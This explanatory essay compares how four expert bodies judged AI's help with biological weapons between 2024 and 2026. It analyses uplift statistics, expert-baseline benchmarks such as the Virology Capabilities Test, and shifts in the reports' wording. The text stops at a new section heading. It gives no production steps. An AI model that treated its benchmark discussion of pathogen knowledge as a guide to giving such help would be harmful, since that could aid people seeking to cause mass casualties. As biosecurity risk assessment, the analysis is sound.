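# How expert reports judged AI's help with biological weapons, 2024 to 2026

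## The reports, their authors and the question they were asked

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin used to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty from the 1970s, bans such weapons, but the knowledge behind them overlaps heavily with ordinary medical research. Specialists have long asked whether new techniques would allow small groups to make them, and two kinds of software extended that question to AI. AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold, released in 2021, predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and software like this might help a trained biologist design a new weapon. ChatGPT, released in 2022, is a chatbot that will discuss almost any subject, including laboratory biology, and might help an untrained person make a known one.

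The International AI Safety Report reviewed the evidence between 2024 and 2026, as did a committee of the US National Academies, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a scientific panel set up by the United Nations. All four took seriously the possibility that AI could help with biological weapons, but none claimed to have measured how much it changes the chance of an attack. Their remits differed a good deal. For instance, the National Academies committee left general chatbots out of its study, so its findings neither support nor contradict the others' conclusions about them.

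### The four bodies

The International AI Safety Report began with a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on work published before December 2025.

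More than 30 people wrote that edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, to civil society groups, and to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers kept full discretion over the text, so a country's place on the advisory panel means only that its nominee gave technical feedback. They make no specific policy recommendations. They also depend on what others publish, which is a handicap in this field because, as Bengio and colleagues note, some biological test results stay unpublished due to their sensitivity and data on how states use AI is often classified.

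The team issued shorter updates between the two full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in *First Key Update* that the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. The update covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks, including biological ones. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

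The American study began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order called for an assessment of how AI could increase biosecurity risks, meaning risks of deliberate or accidental biological harm. The Department of Defense asked the National Academies, private non-profit institutions that advise on science, to carry out the assessment, and paid for it. The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) in March of that year. Its committee had twelve members, mostly academic biologists and computer scientists, with a few from industry, including Microsoft and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

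The document is a "consensus study report", which at the National Academies means that a committee agrees on the findings, independent reviewers examine the draft, and the result becomes the institutions' own position. Nine reviewers read this draft, but they did not see the final version and were not asked to endorse it. Unlike Bengio's team, the committee made recommendations. It read no classified material and did not intend a threat assessment, so the study covers what the tools can do, not who might want to misuse them. The committee was asked to focus on agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, but it chose to look at smaller-scale threats as well.

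The AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced AI models. Until late 2025 it shared its results mainly with officials and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 18 December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Ministers wanted the report to improve public understanding and inform policy, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

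Institute staff wrote the trends report mainly from their own data, and they warn that it is neither a literature review nor a forecast. They do not name the models they tested, they withhold details of the riskiest tasks, and they describe no outside review. The report therefore gives one institution's judgement of its own experiments, which outsiders cannot rerun. But developers gave the institute access that a reviewer of published papers would not have, to some models before release and to some versions with different safeguards from the public ones. Staff think their figures may understate what models can do, because they did not always give a model the most computing power or build specialised software around it.

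The UN panel is the newest of the four bodies. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025. Its 40 members come from all five of the UN's regional groups and serve in a personal capacity for three years. They first met in March 2026 and published their report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to agree with every point in it. The panel will consult outside experts more widely later.

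The resolution confines the panel to non-military matters, so it does not cover state weapons programmes. The panel also listed malicious use of biology by non-state actors among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. Its next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the United Nations.

The AI Security Institute plans regular editions of its trends report, but neither the institute nor the National Academies appears to have published a follow-up report on this subject by early December 2026.

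| Date | Report | Commissioned by | Written by | Review | Coverage | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 and January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, interim and first editions | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Bengio and a team of experts | Advisory panel of country nominees | General-purpose AI, including wider issues such as bias and privacy | No later than January 2025 |
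| March 2025 | National Academies | US Department of Defense, under Executive Order 14110 | Committee of 12 | Nine independent reviewers | Biological tools; general chatbots excluded | Public evidence meetings ended in October 2024 |
| October 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, first Key Update | Bletchley mandate | Bengio, lead writers and a writing group | Advisory panel, technical feedback | New capabilities and the risks they affect | Includes results from August 2025 |
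| November 2025 | Bengio, second Key Update | Bletchley mandate | Bengio's team | Advisory panel, technical feedback | Safeguards and risk management | No later than November 2025 |
| 18 December 2025 | AI Security Institute | UK government | Institute staff | None described | The institute's own tests, mainly of language models | Models released up to October 2025 |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, second edition | Bletchley mandate | More than 30 writers | Specialists, advisory panel, senior advisers, companies, civil society | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Work published before December 2025 |
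| July 2026 | United Nations | UN General Assembly | Panel of 40 | Panel's own deliberation; outside consultation to follow | Opportunities and risks of AI; military uses excluded | Sources as late as June 2026 |

The last column matters especially because the field moves quickly. The National Academies committee finished its public meetings before any of the 2025 models existed. The AI Security Institute's report and the second International Report cover almost the same period. As of December 2026, the newest model in the institute's data is more than a year old.

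### Chatbots and biological tools

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and the "agents" that carry out multi-step work on a computer. A biological tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or designs molecules, proteins or genomes. The National Academies committee set its scope by training data. It included models trained on DNA, RNA or protein data and language models that developers had adapted with such data, but excluded ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

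In the International Report, Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI more broadly than usual. They include AlphaFold 3, a later version of the protein predictor, and Evo 2, a model that works with genomes, because people can adapt them to many tasks within biology. Under the more usual definition, both are biological tools, since neither can do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter. A statement about "general-purpose AI" in the report may therefore rest on evidence about a genome model. Readers would need to check which kind of model the evidence concerns before comparing the statement with one from the AI Security Institute, whose staff mainly tested language models.

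The distinction is also becoming less clear in practice. AI agents can now operate specialised biological software for users, who can type a request in plain English without learning how the software works. The National Academies committee considered this as a future development. By 2026 Bengio's team treated it as current, but noted that there is little research on how much easier it makes the tools to use.

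### What uplift means and how to read it

Most of the argument is about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. Bengio and colleagues describe an uplift study as one that compares people who have an AI model with people who have some baseline, such as the internet alone. The AI Security Institute uses nearly the same definition. The National Academies committee used the word more loosely. It wrote "∆AI" for the capability that biological tools add beyond what was possible without them, and assessed this by examining the technology rather than by comparing how people performed with and without it.

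In a hypothetical trial, 100 people attempt a laboratory task. Fifty may use only the internet, and five of them (10%) succeed. The other fifty may also use an AI model, and ten of them (20%) succeed. The uplift can be described as a ratio of 2 or a gain of 10 percentage points. Both descriptions are correct, but they can leave different impressions. If the success rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, the ratio would still be 2, but the gain would be 0.1 percentage points.

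If the same trial were run again with new people, chance alone would change the result. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. By convention they use a 95% interval, which means that over many repeated trials, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. For the invented trial, the interval runs from about 4 points worse with AI to about 24 points better. As a ratio, it runs from about 0.7 to 5.4.

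That interval includes zero, so a researcher would call the result "not statistically significant". The data fit a gain of 20 points about as well as a gain of zero, so the result does not show that AI did not help. If AI really doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 6 to 14 points, which excludes zero.

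According to Bengio and colleagues, uplift studies before 2025 found small effects or none, and the results were generally not statistically significant. The studies also had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. Such results cannot establish that AI helps, and they can rule out a substantial effect only if their confidence intervals are narrow enough to exclude one.

Some studies report odds, which are easy to misread. Odds are successes divided by failures. In the invented trial, the success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, but the odds rose from 1/9 to 1/4, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for one virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no difference,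 so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The success rate itself rose by less than 4.7 times, by an amount that depends on where it started. A 10% rate would rise to about 34%, and a 50% rate to about 82%.

"Baseline" has a second meaning that causes similar trouble. When researchers test a model on its own, the baseline is the score of human experts on the same questions. On the institute's open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%, so a model "60% better than experts" would score about 61% (1.6 × 38). Such a score measures the model's knowledge rather than uplift, which also depends on a person asking the right questions and acting on the answers.

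It also matters who that person is. A novice is broadly someone without training in the relevant biology, but each study defines the term differently, and both a biology student and an office worker may count as novices. The AI Security Institute refers to "novices", "non-experts" and people without a scientific background, and its glossary defines a non-expert only for cybersecurity. Researchers still disagree about whether harmful AI capabilities mainly enable beginners or mainly save time for skilled people, and a trial on one group provides little evidence about the other.

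Almost nobody tests the dangerous task itself. Testing it or publishing the results could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and could give useful information to people who would misuse it. Researchers instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that require similar skills, such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a medicine. How far the results apply to weapons work depends on how similar the skills are, which experts mostly have to judge without a direct test.

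## What each report concluded, and how the wording changed

Almost nobody tests the dangerous task itself, so the reports' conclusions depend a lot on how their writers described indirect evidence. In May 2024 Bengio's team found "no strong evidence" that the AI systems of the time posed a biological weapons risk. By February 2026 the team stated as fact that AI can supply information about making such weapons and matches experts on many relevant tests. The team's statements about the risk itself changed much less. In both years it thought the evidence was too thin to say how much AI would help an attacker, but the later wording sounds considerably more worried.

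### The headline statements in order

On biological weapons, the executive summary of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said, "There is no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk." It based this on the few available studies, which did not clearly show AI helping malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than the internet would. It added that researchers had hardly assessed future large-scale threats, which were "hard to rule out".

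Eight months later, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stated that AI systems had shown "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" for reproducing known weapons. In new experiments, one system sometimes produced better plans for making a biological weapon than experts with internet access did. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. But real attempts to develop such weapons "still require substantial additional resources and expertise". A full assessment is also difficult because governments keep much of the relevant research secret.

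That edition was partly out of date when it appeared, because OpenAI had announced a much stronger model, o3, after the team finished the main text. In an added note, the chair warned that AI had improved since then and that nobody yet had the information to confirm or rule out major new risks from o3.

In March 2025, the National Academies committee judged three uses of biological tools separately. The tools could already design toxins, though the committee expected any resulting harm to stay local. They "may be capable" of modelling some narrow features related to the severity of the disease a pathogen causes. No tool "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo" (from scratch). The committee also wrote that the tools "do not necessarily reduce the bottlenecks and barriers" to physical production, although better automated laboratories might do so later.

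The strongest sentence in the International Report series is in the key information box of the first Key Update, from October 2025, where Bengio and colleagues wrote that "AI capabilities are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", while also strengthening defences. They open the section on biology with a weaker claim, that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", and call the evidence "limited and contested". They also describe significant debate about whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers.

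The phrases "are uplifting" and "could soon assist" are hard to reconcile, possibly because the sentence in the box covers both cyberattacks and biological weapons. The team could point to companies' reports of criminals and state-linked groups already using AI for cyberattacks, but it offered nothing comparable for biology. The longer passage is therefore the better guide to what the team thought about biological weapons, and quoting only the box overstates the team's view.

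A month later, the second Key Update (Bengio, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported that three leading companies had strengthened the safeguards on new models because their own testing "could not rule out the possibility" that people could misuse the models to help create biological weapons.

The AI Security Institute was much more direct in December. It reported that models "now outperform PhD-level experts" at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and troubleshooting laboratory work. It also reported that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding", and that novices with a language model can succeed at hard tasks in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material. These claims are about scientific skills that have both good and bad uses. The institute mentions "misuse risk" in its biology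 findings but does not say how close anyone is to a weapon, and it cautions that its tests do not capture everything that determines real-world impact.

In the second full edition, from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues begin their summary of the subject by stating that "General-purpose AI systems can provide information about biological and chemical weapons development". They then say that developers "could not exclude the possibility" that models released in 2025 could help novices develop such weapons. They end by saying it is "difficult to assess" how far material barriers still constrain people.

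Finally, the United Nations panel wrote in July 2026 that studies show "AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". The sentence appears in a list of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The panel is more tentative in the executive summary, where it lists biotechnology as one of six fields in which AI "may allow novice private actors" to do harm. When it released the report, the panel emphasized safeguards in general rather than biology. The central warning on the United Nations page for the report is that these safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

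### Claim by claim

The table sorts these statements into five claims. "Stated flatly" means the report makes the claim without a qualifier. "Hedged" means it adds a qualifier such as "some", "may" or "suggest". "Left open" means it raises the question but finds the evidence inconclusive. Material barriers are the difficulties of getting equipment and controlled materials and of physically producing an agent. The marks for the interim and first editions and the National Academies study are based on their summaries. The marks for the other reports are based on both the summaries and the passages on biology.

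| Claim | Interim edition, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | National Academies, March 2025 | First Key Update, October 2025 | AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 | United Nations, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplies relevant information | Hedged | Hedged | Not addressed | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Not addressed |
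| AI matches experts on tests | Not addressed | Hedged | Not addressed | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Not addressed |
| AI helps novices | Left open | Hedged | Not addressed | Hedged | Stated flatly | Left open in the summary, hedged in the text | Hedged in the summary, stated flatly in the text |
| Material barriers still hold | Not addressed | Stated flatly | Stated flatly | Not addressed | Not addressed | Left open | Not addressed |
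| Overall risk has risen | Left open | Left open | Not addressed | Stated flatly in the box, left open in the text | Not addressed | Left open | Left open |

Some of these marks are debatable. The interim summary mentions only "growing capabilities related to biology", which is a weak form of the first claim. The first edition's summary does not name novices, but AI that gives troubleshooting guidance gives some help to people who lack expertise, so "hedged" seems closer than "not addressed". The AI Security Institute's flat mark for novices concerns laboratory plans and tasks, not weapons. The National Academies column is mostly empty because the committee excluded chatbots, and its least hedged positive finding, on toxin design, fits none of the five claims.

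By late 2025, writers who addressed the first two claims no longer hedged them. Both concern what a model can do by itself, which researchers can test cheaply and repeatedly. The claim that overall risk had risen appeared without qualification only in the box of the first Key Update. The wording on material barriers became less certain over time.

### What "could not exclude" means

"Could not exclude the possibility" means that a developer's tests did not settle whether its model can help a novice build a weapon. In the body of the second edition, Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" of the capability and called its approach precautionary, and that Anthropic's testing had not definitively shown that its model reached the company's threshold. "Can assist" would be a much stronger claim, requiring evidence that people do better with the model than without it.

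In the previous section's invented trial, the confidence interval stretched from slightly worse with AI to much better. A researcher could truthfully report that the trial gave no clear evidence of uplift, which resembles the wording of May 2024, or that it did not exclude a large uplift, which resembles the wording of February 2026. Since both descriptions fit the same data, they do not contradict each other, and the change in wording does not show that AI became more dangerous in between. The 2024 wording discourages readers from believing in a danger that nobody has demonstrated, and the 2026 wording discourages them from dismissing one that nobody has disproved.

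The significance of the phrase also depends on the test. It is worrying if a developer still cannot exclude serious help after a large, realistic trial. The same result from a short quiz means little, because the quiz could hardly have excluded anything.

The claim's wording also varies within the 2026 edition. In the list of key developments and the key information box, the developers could not exclude the possibility that their models would "meaningfully" help novices. The executive summary omits "meaningfully", which makes the claim close to trivial, since no test could show that a chatbot gives no help at all to any novice. In the introduction, the developers could not "confidently" rule out such help, which suggests that they may have thought it unlikely. The version with "meaningfully" is the better guide to what the companies failed to exclude, because their safety policies set thresholds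 for serious help, not for any help.

I still think the phrase "hard to rule out" is meaningful. The interim report used it for future threats. By late 2025, the same doubt applied to models that companies were already selling. They were also the first models for which OpenAI and Anthropic had turned on these stronger protections. Either test results had moved closer to the companies' thresholds or the companies had become more cautious, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

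The source of the doubt also changed. In 2024 the writers were giving their own judgement of published studies, but in the two Key Updates and the second edition they were mostly reporting what a few companies had concluded about their own models. The sentence correctly states what those companies decided, but its value as evidence about the risk depends on how good their tests were.

The National Academies committee wrote that tools "do not necessarily reduce" production barriers. Taken literally, this means only that a reduction is not guaranteed, so the tools could still reduce the barriers quite often. The committee was firmer elsewhere in its summary, where it called physical production "a significant bottleneck and barrier".

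The United Nations panel was confident that the expertise needed is falling, but considered the amount and the consequences unknown. In February, Bengio and colleagues similarly described substantial uncertainty about "how much" AI increases the overall level of risk. Strictly, that wording allows for almost no increase, but many readers will take it to mean that AI does increase the risk and that only the size of the increase is in doubt, which the evidence in that chapter does not establish.

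### Two verdicts on uplift in one chapter

The second edition assesses twice whether AI helps people more than the internet does. Under a heading that includes the word "mixed" for the evidence of real-world uplift, Bengio and colleagues describe one recent trial in which AI without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks, compared with the internet alone. They contrast this with earlier trials that found small effects or none. Later in the chapter, in a paragraph on what had changed since January 2025, they write that controlled studies and new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) suggest AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". They add that larger studies must confirm this.

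The two passages can be reconciled, because "mixed" describes the whole record, including trials of models that were old by 2026, while "substantially more" describes the newest results. It is reasonable to give the newest results more weight, since a null result for a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence about a 2025 one. The writers note that the earlier trials were small and soon went out of date as models improved.

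However, the support for the second passage is weaker than it sounds. Of the three sources the writers cite, one is the Anthropic document they had already cited for the recent trial, so the passage partly counts the same result twice. Another is a test of virology troubleshooting that compares a model's answers with those of experts, so it measures knowledge rather than uplift. The writers were therefore right to use the word "suggest" and to call for larger studies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped pay for another trial with novices, but the trial's results had not been reported when the team finished writing.

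I think the team leaned towards the view that recent models help more than the internet with at least some relevant tasks, but had no firm view on how far this would carry over to a real weapon. The executive summary includes neither judgement. It reports that developers could not rule out the possibility of help, but omits that one trial had found substantial help and that several had not.

### New evidence, or a new kind of document

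*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia post comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions, describes the past year as a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. This is about right for tests of knowledge, where the changes in wording clearly follow changes in evidence. The January 2025 edition could cite one system that "sometimes" did better than experts at planning. A year later, the 2026 edition could cite many benchmarks on which AI systems matched or exceeded expert scores, and the AI Security Institute had found the same in its own unpublished question sets.

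New evidence also overtook part of the National Academies study, which had found that no tool could "currently" design a virus from scratch. Less than a year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had used a biological model to generate a heavily modified virus, though one that infects bacteria rather than people. People may disagree about whether a modified virus counts as one designed from scratch. The committee had expected such findings to become outdated, however, and recommended an "if-then" approach, in which officials decide in advance which new kinds of data or capabilities would lead them to reassess the risk.

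The change in wording on material barriers is harder to explain by new evidence. The January 2025 edition said that real attempts "still require" substantial resources and expertise, while the February 2026 edition called the importance of material barriers "difficult to assess". Yet the later chapter reports no evidence that equipment or controlled materials had become easier to get, and it cites experts who think these remain serious obstacles for novices. I suspect the wording changed because the first edition had put resources and expertise in a single claim. The team probably could no longer defend that claim once models did well on tests of expertise, and it had little new evidence about resources. If so, the team became less confident in the barriers without finding that they had fallen.

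Some differences come from changes in the report's scope and format. Because the second edition covers only "emerging risks", biology makes up a larger share of the risks, and it also appears in a new one-page list of key developments near the front. Neither change is evidence of whether the danger grew. Every chapter now also has a passage on gaps in the evidence, so some of the doubts in the 2026 edition may have existed in 2025 without a section for them.

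The first Key Update was meant to cover only areas that had changed significantly since January, so it was likely to sound more urgent than a full survey. It is also short, and having only one line of a box for a contested subject probably contributed to the unqualified wording "are uplifting". The second edition, written by much the same team four months later with far more space, does not repeat that claim.

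The National Academies committee was assessing different software, so its study's calmer tone does not mean that experts became less worried between January and October 2025. The AI Security Institute could write with fewer qualifications than Bengio's team partly because its staff were describing their own measurements and did not have to reconcile them with other people's.

The United Nations statement is the hardest to interpret. The panel wrote that "studies show" the expertise threshold is falling, which is a firmer claim than any in the February chapter about what AI does for would-be attackers. The panel could draw on work from the first half of 2026, but it gives no reference for those studies and covers the subject in one sentence of a preliminary report that ranges from farming to elections. The firmer wording could reflect newer results, or it could just result from 40 people summarising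 a long argument in a line. Until the panel names the studies, the sentence is better treated as a summary of expert opinion in mid-2026 than as additional evidence of uplift.

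## Tests of what the models know

By late 2025, the reports had stopped qualifying their claim that AI matches experts. The claim rests on biology tests that models take alone. The leading models now consistently beat specialists on most of these tests, but experts disagree about how much one can infer about danger from a high score.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known result comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Most of the team came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the test's 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. The team wanted questions that nobody could answer with a quick web search. They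 chose methods useful for both medicine and misuse, but left out openly hazardous material.

Each question lists four to ten statements. An answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, because four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024. But an answer with only one mistake also scores zero.

Experts averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Both scores look low, and the difference looks large, because a question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If every question had six statements and mistakes were independent of one another, someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 87% correctly would get about 43%. A lead of nine percentage points on single statements would therefore nearly double the score.

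The conditions for the experts were fair but not very realistic. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that SecureBio's experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A working virologist can ask a colleague or come back to the problem the next day. The test therefore shows that o3 beat specialists who worked alone for up to half an hour on each question.

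### How the result became "94% of domain experts"

The virologists answered questions from their own specialities, and the researchers compared each person's score with o3's on the same questions. The model scored higher than 94% of the virologists, but it got more than half of the questions on the full test wrong.

In the first Key Update, from October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that language models could troubleshoot virology protocols better than "94% of tested subject experts". In February 2026, the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), used the phrase "outperformed 94% of domain experts". Without the word "tested", this can sound like a claim about all virologists.

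Both versions also leave out the most impressive detail, that the experts were tested in their own fields. On the other hand, "troubleshooting virology lab protocols" suggests helping someone with a failed experiment, when o3 was choosing among written statements. A fuller version would be that o3 scored higher than 94% of the virologists who took the test, on written questions from their own fields.

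### The AI Security Institute's question sets

The AI Security Institute wrote its own tests and keeps them private, which makes it less likely that models saw the answers in training. It has one set for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge.

Institute researchers Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that software can easily mark multiple-choice answers, while open-ended answers are harder to mark but give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. Several language models mark the answers to the troubleshooting questions, and institute staff are still working on how to check the models' marking. If these models tended to give higher marks to the fluent style of other models,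 the scores would exaggerate AI's lead over human experts.

In the human comparison group, four or more years in biosecurity policy could count as equivalent to a PhD, so "PhD-level" does not always mean someone who works in a laboratory. The group scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

The institute plots its results by each model's release date. On that basis, models first passed the biology baseline in the first quarter of 2024 and the chemistry baseline in the third quarter. A model first beat experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by the December 2025 report every leading model the institute tested could do so.

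Models took longer to beat the experts on questions with pictures, first doing so in the second quarter of 2025, on two of the three tasks. For these questions, staff imitated how a novice might ask for help, for instance with a photograph of bacterial colonies in a dish.

### What "60% better" means

The AI Security Institute reports that models exceed its experts by "up to 60%" on open-ended questions and are "up to 90% better" at troubleshooting. Both figures are relative to the experts' score, which the charts set at 1.0. On its website, the institute describes biology models as 0.4 below that score in 2022 and 0.6 above it in 2025.

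On that scale, the 2022 models scored about 23% in biology. The best 2025 model scored 61% and the experts 38%, a lead of about 23 percentage points. The "60%" is that lead as a share of the experts' score. A reader who took it to mean percentage points would think the model scored 98%. In troubleshooting, the experts scored 44%, and the detailed results put the model's lead at "almost 90%". This must also be a share of the experts' score, because a lead of 90 points would put the model at 134%. The model therefore scored about 83%.

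A relative gain also depends on how hard the experts found the test. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 did 98% better than the experts, compared with a 60% gain on the institute's biology questions. Yet its lead of 21.7 percentage points was slightly smaller than the lead on those questions. When experts do well, a large relative gain is impossible. Experts scored 64% on one of the picture tasks, so even a perfect score would be only 56% better.

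### The International Report's chart

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the same kind of chart. Each line shows the best AI score so far on one test as a percentage of the expert score, so the lines can never fall. The caption says the best models "approach or exceed" expert performance on a range of tests, which is slightly weaker than the "match or exceed" in the chapter's summary.

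All the data come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which report their tests differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the companies' documents for three models. The documents for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, with slightly different questions from the final version. OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline without confidence intervals, and Google did the opposite.

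These differences could change the size of a model's lead over the experts or the date when it passed them. They probably do not explain why the models led, because the AI Security Institute got similar results with its own questions. This agreement is valuable because the institute does not sell models.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have outscored the ones in these reports. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-5.5, with its external biology filters turned off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test and beat every expert who had taken it. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten all the experts before.

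The score had risen by about eight percentage points since o3, and the share of experts beaten had risen from 94% to 100%. That share cannot go higher, so it is no longer useful for tracking progress. Companies have released stronger models since April, and the best of them would probably score above 52.0%.

Models that anyone can download have also caught up with the 2025 leaders. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores for 13 of them on the 107 text-only questions from a revised version of the virology test, on which experts scored 21.1%. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. These results show that models beyond any company's control can beat virologists on this kind of test, though the scores are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's because the questions differ and the ones with pictures are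 missing.

SecureBio has a similar test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on viruses that specialists consider especially open to misuse. All 13 models beat the expert score of 31%, with results from 48.3% to 61%.

Refusals make some comparisons unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the human pathogen test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the score partly measures willingness to help. If researchers leave refusals out, the questions the model answered may be easier or harder than those it refused. GPT-5.5 refused none of the virology questions, so refusals did not affect its score of 52.0%.

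The table gives each lead both ways. World Class Biology is a SecureBio test of very rare knowledge, with written answers. The institute's figures are approximate because they come from its ratios.

| Test | Experts | Model | Model's score | Relative gain | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | o3, 2025 | 43.8% | 98% | 21.7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Early GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% | 135% | 29.9 |
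| Virology test, revised, text only | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 2026 | 56.4% | 167% | 35.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | Early GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 64.7% | 109% | 33.7 |
| World Class Biology | 14% | Early GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 53.2% | 280% | 39.2 |
| AI Security Institute, biology questions | 38% | Best model, 2025 | About 61% | 60% | About 23 |
| AI Security Institute, biology troubleshooting | 44% | Best model, 2025 | About 83% | Almost 90% | About 39 |

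Both leads are about 39 percentage points, but the relative gain on World Class Biology is about three times the relative gain on the institute's troubleshooting questions.

### From a test score to a risk

Written questions about laboratory problems test only part of laboratory work. The question writer has already noticed that something went wrong and picked out the details that matter. A novice has to do both before asking for help, and then carry out the advice by hand. The institute's picture questions address part of this problem because they copy the way a novice would ask.

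The second edition cites o3's virology result as evidence that AI can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain in the laboratory. The claim is fair if those kinds are facts that laboratory workers learn from experience and seldom write down. The test cannot show whether anyone would learn to handle delicate material by reading the model's answers.

Models that know the facts can still fail at tasks done on a computer. The AI Security Institute asked models to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use routinely. The models got better at finding the right sequences in online databases but still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

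When Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to several models, including o3, the novices scored 27.7% on the virology test. o3 had scored 43.8% by itself.

A test score cannot be turned directly into a change in risk. Suppose a harmless project needs a sound plan and then skilled work, and AI raises a novice's chance of having a sound plan from 20% to 40%. If the novice has a 5% chance of doing the work properly, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. If the novice has a 50% chance of doing the work properly, it rises from 10% to 20%. If good plans were already easy to find online, AI might not help at all. A test score doesn't measure any of these probabilities. The risk of an attack also depends on how many people would try, which no biology test can measure.

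These test scores could overstate or understate how useful a model is. Most of the tests allow one question and one answer, while a real user could spend hours asking follow-up questions and comparing several models. That could make a model more useful than its score suggests.

In May 2024, the interim International Report found "no strong evidence" of a biological weapons risk, though models had already passed the institute's biology baseline. The two results are compatible because the baseline was never a threshold for danger. Models' much larger leads over it in 2026 therefore do not by themselves show that the risk has grown.

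The reports all acknowledged this gap when they discussed test results. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* said that the practical value of AI's plans for novices "remains uncertain" and that better evaluations were needed. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues cautioned that laboratory evaluations "may not capture the full complexity of actual weapons development environments".

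The second edition, the most specific, lists "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates" as the main gap in the evidence. It could not determine whether the tests overstated or understated the risk, because most evaluations look at one tool at a time, while a real project might use several.

The AI Security Institute is blunter about the limits of knowledge tests in a post on its methods than in its trends report. The post calls knowledge of a field "insufficient to measure scientific helpfulness" and describes studies of people using AI as the gold standard, though slow and expensive. The trends report includes only a general caution about real-world impact and suggests that the picture results "could significantly widen access to troubleshooting advice". That is a reasonable inference about who can get advice, but it doesn't establish what they could do with it.

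The National Academies committee had no chatbot scores to interpret, and the United Nations panel did not discuss test scores in its passages on biology.

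## Trials in which people planned or answered with AI help

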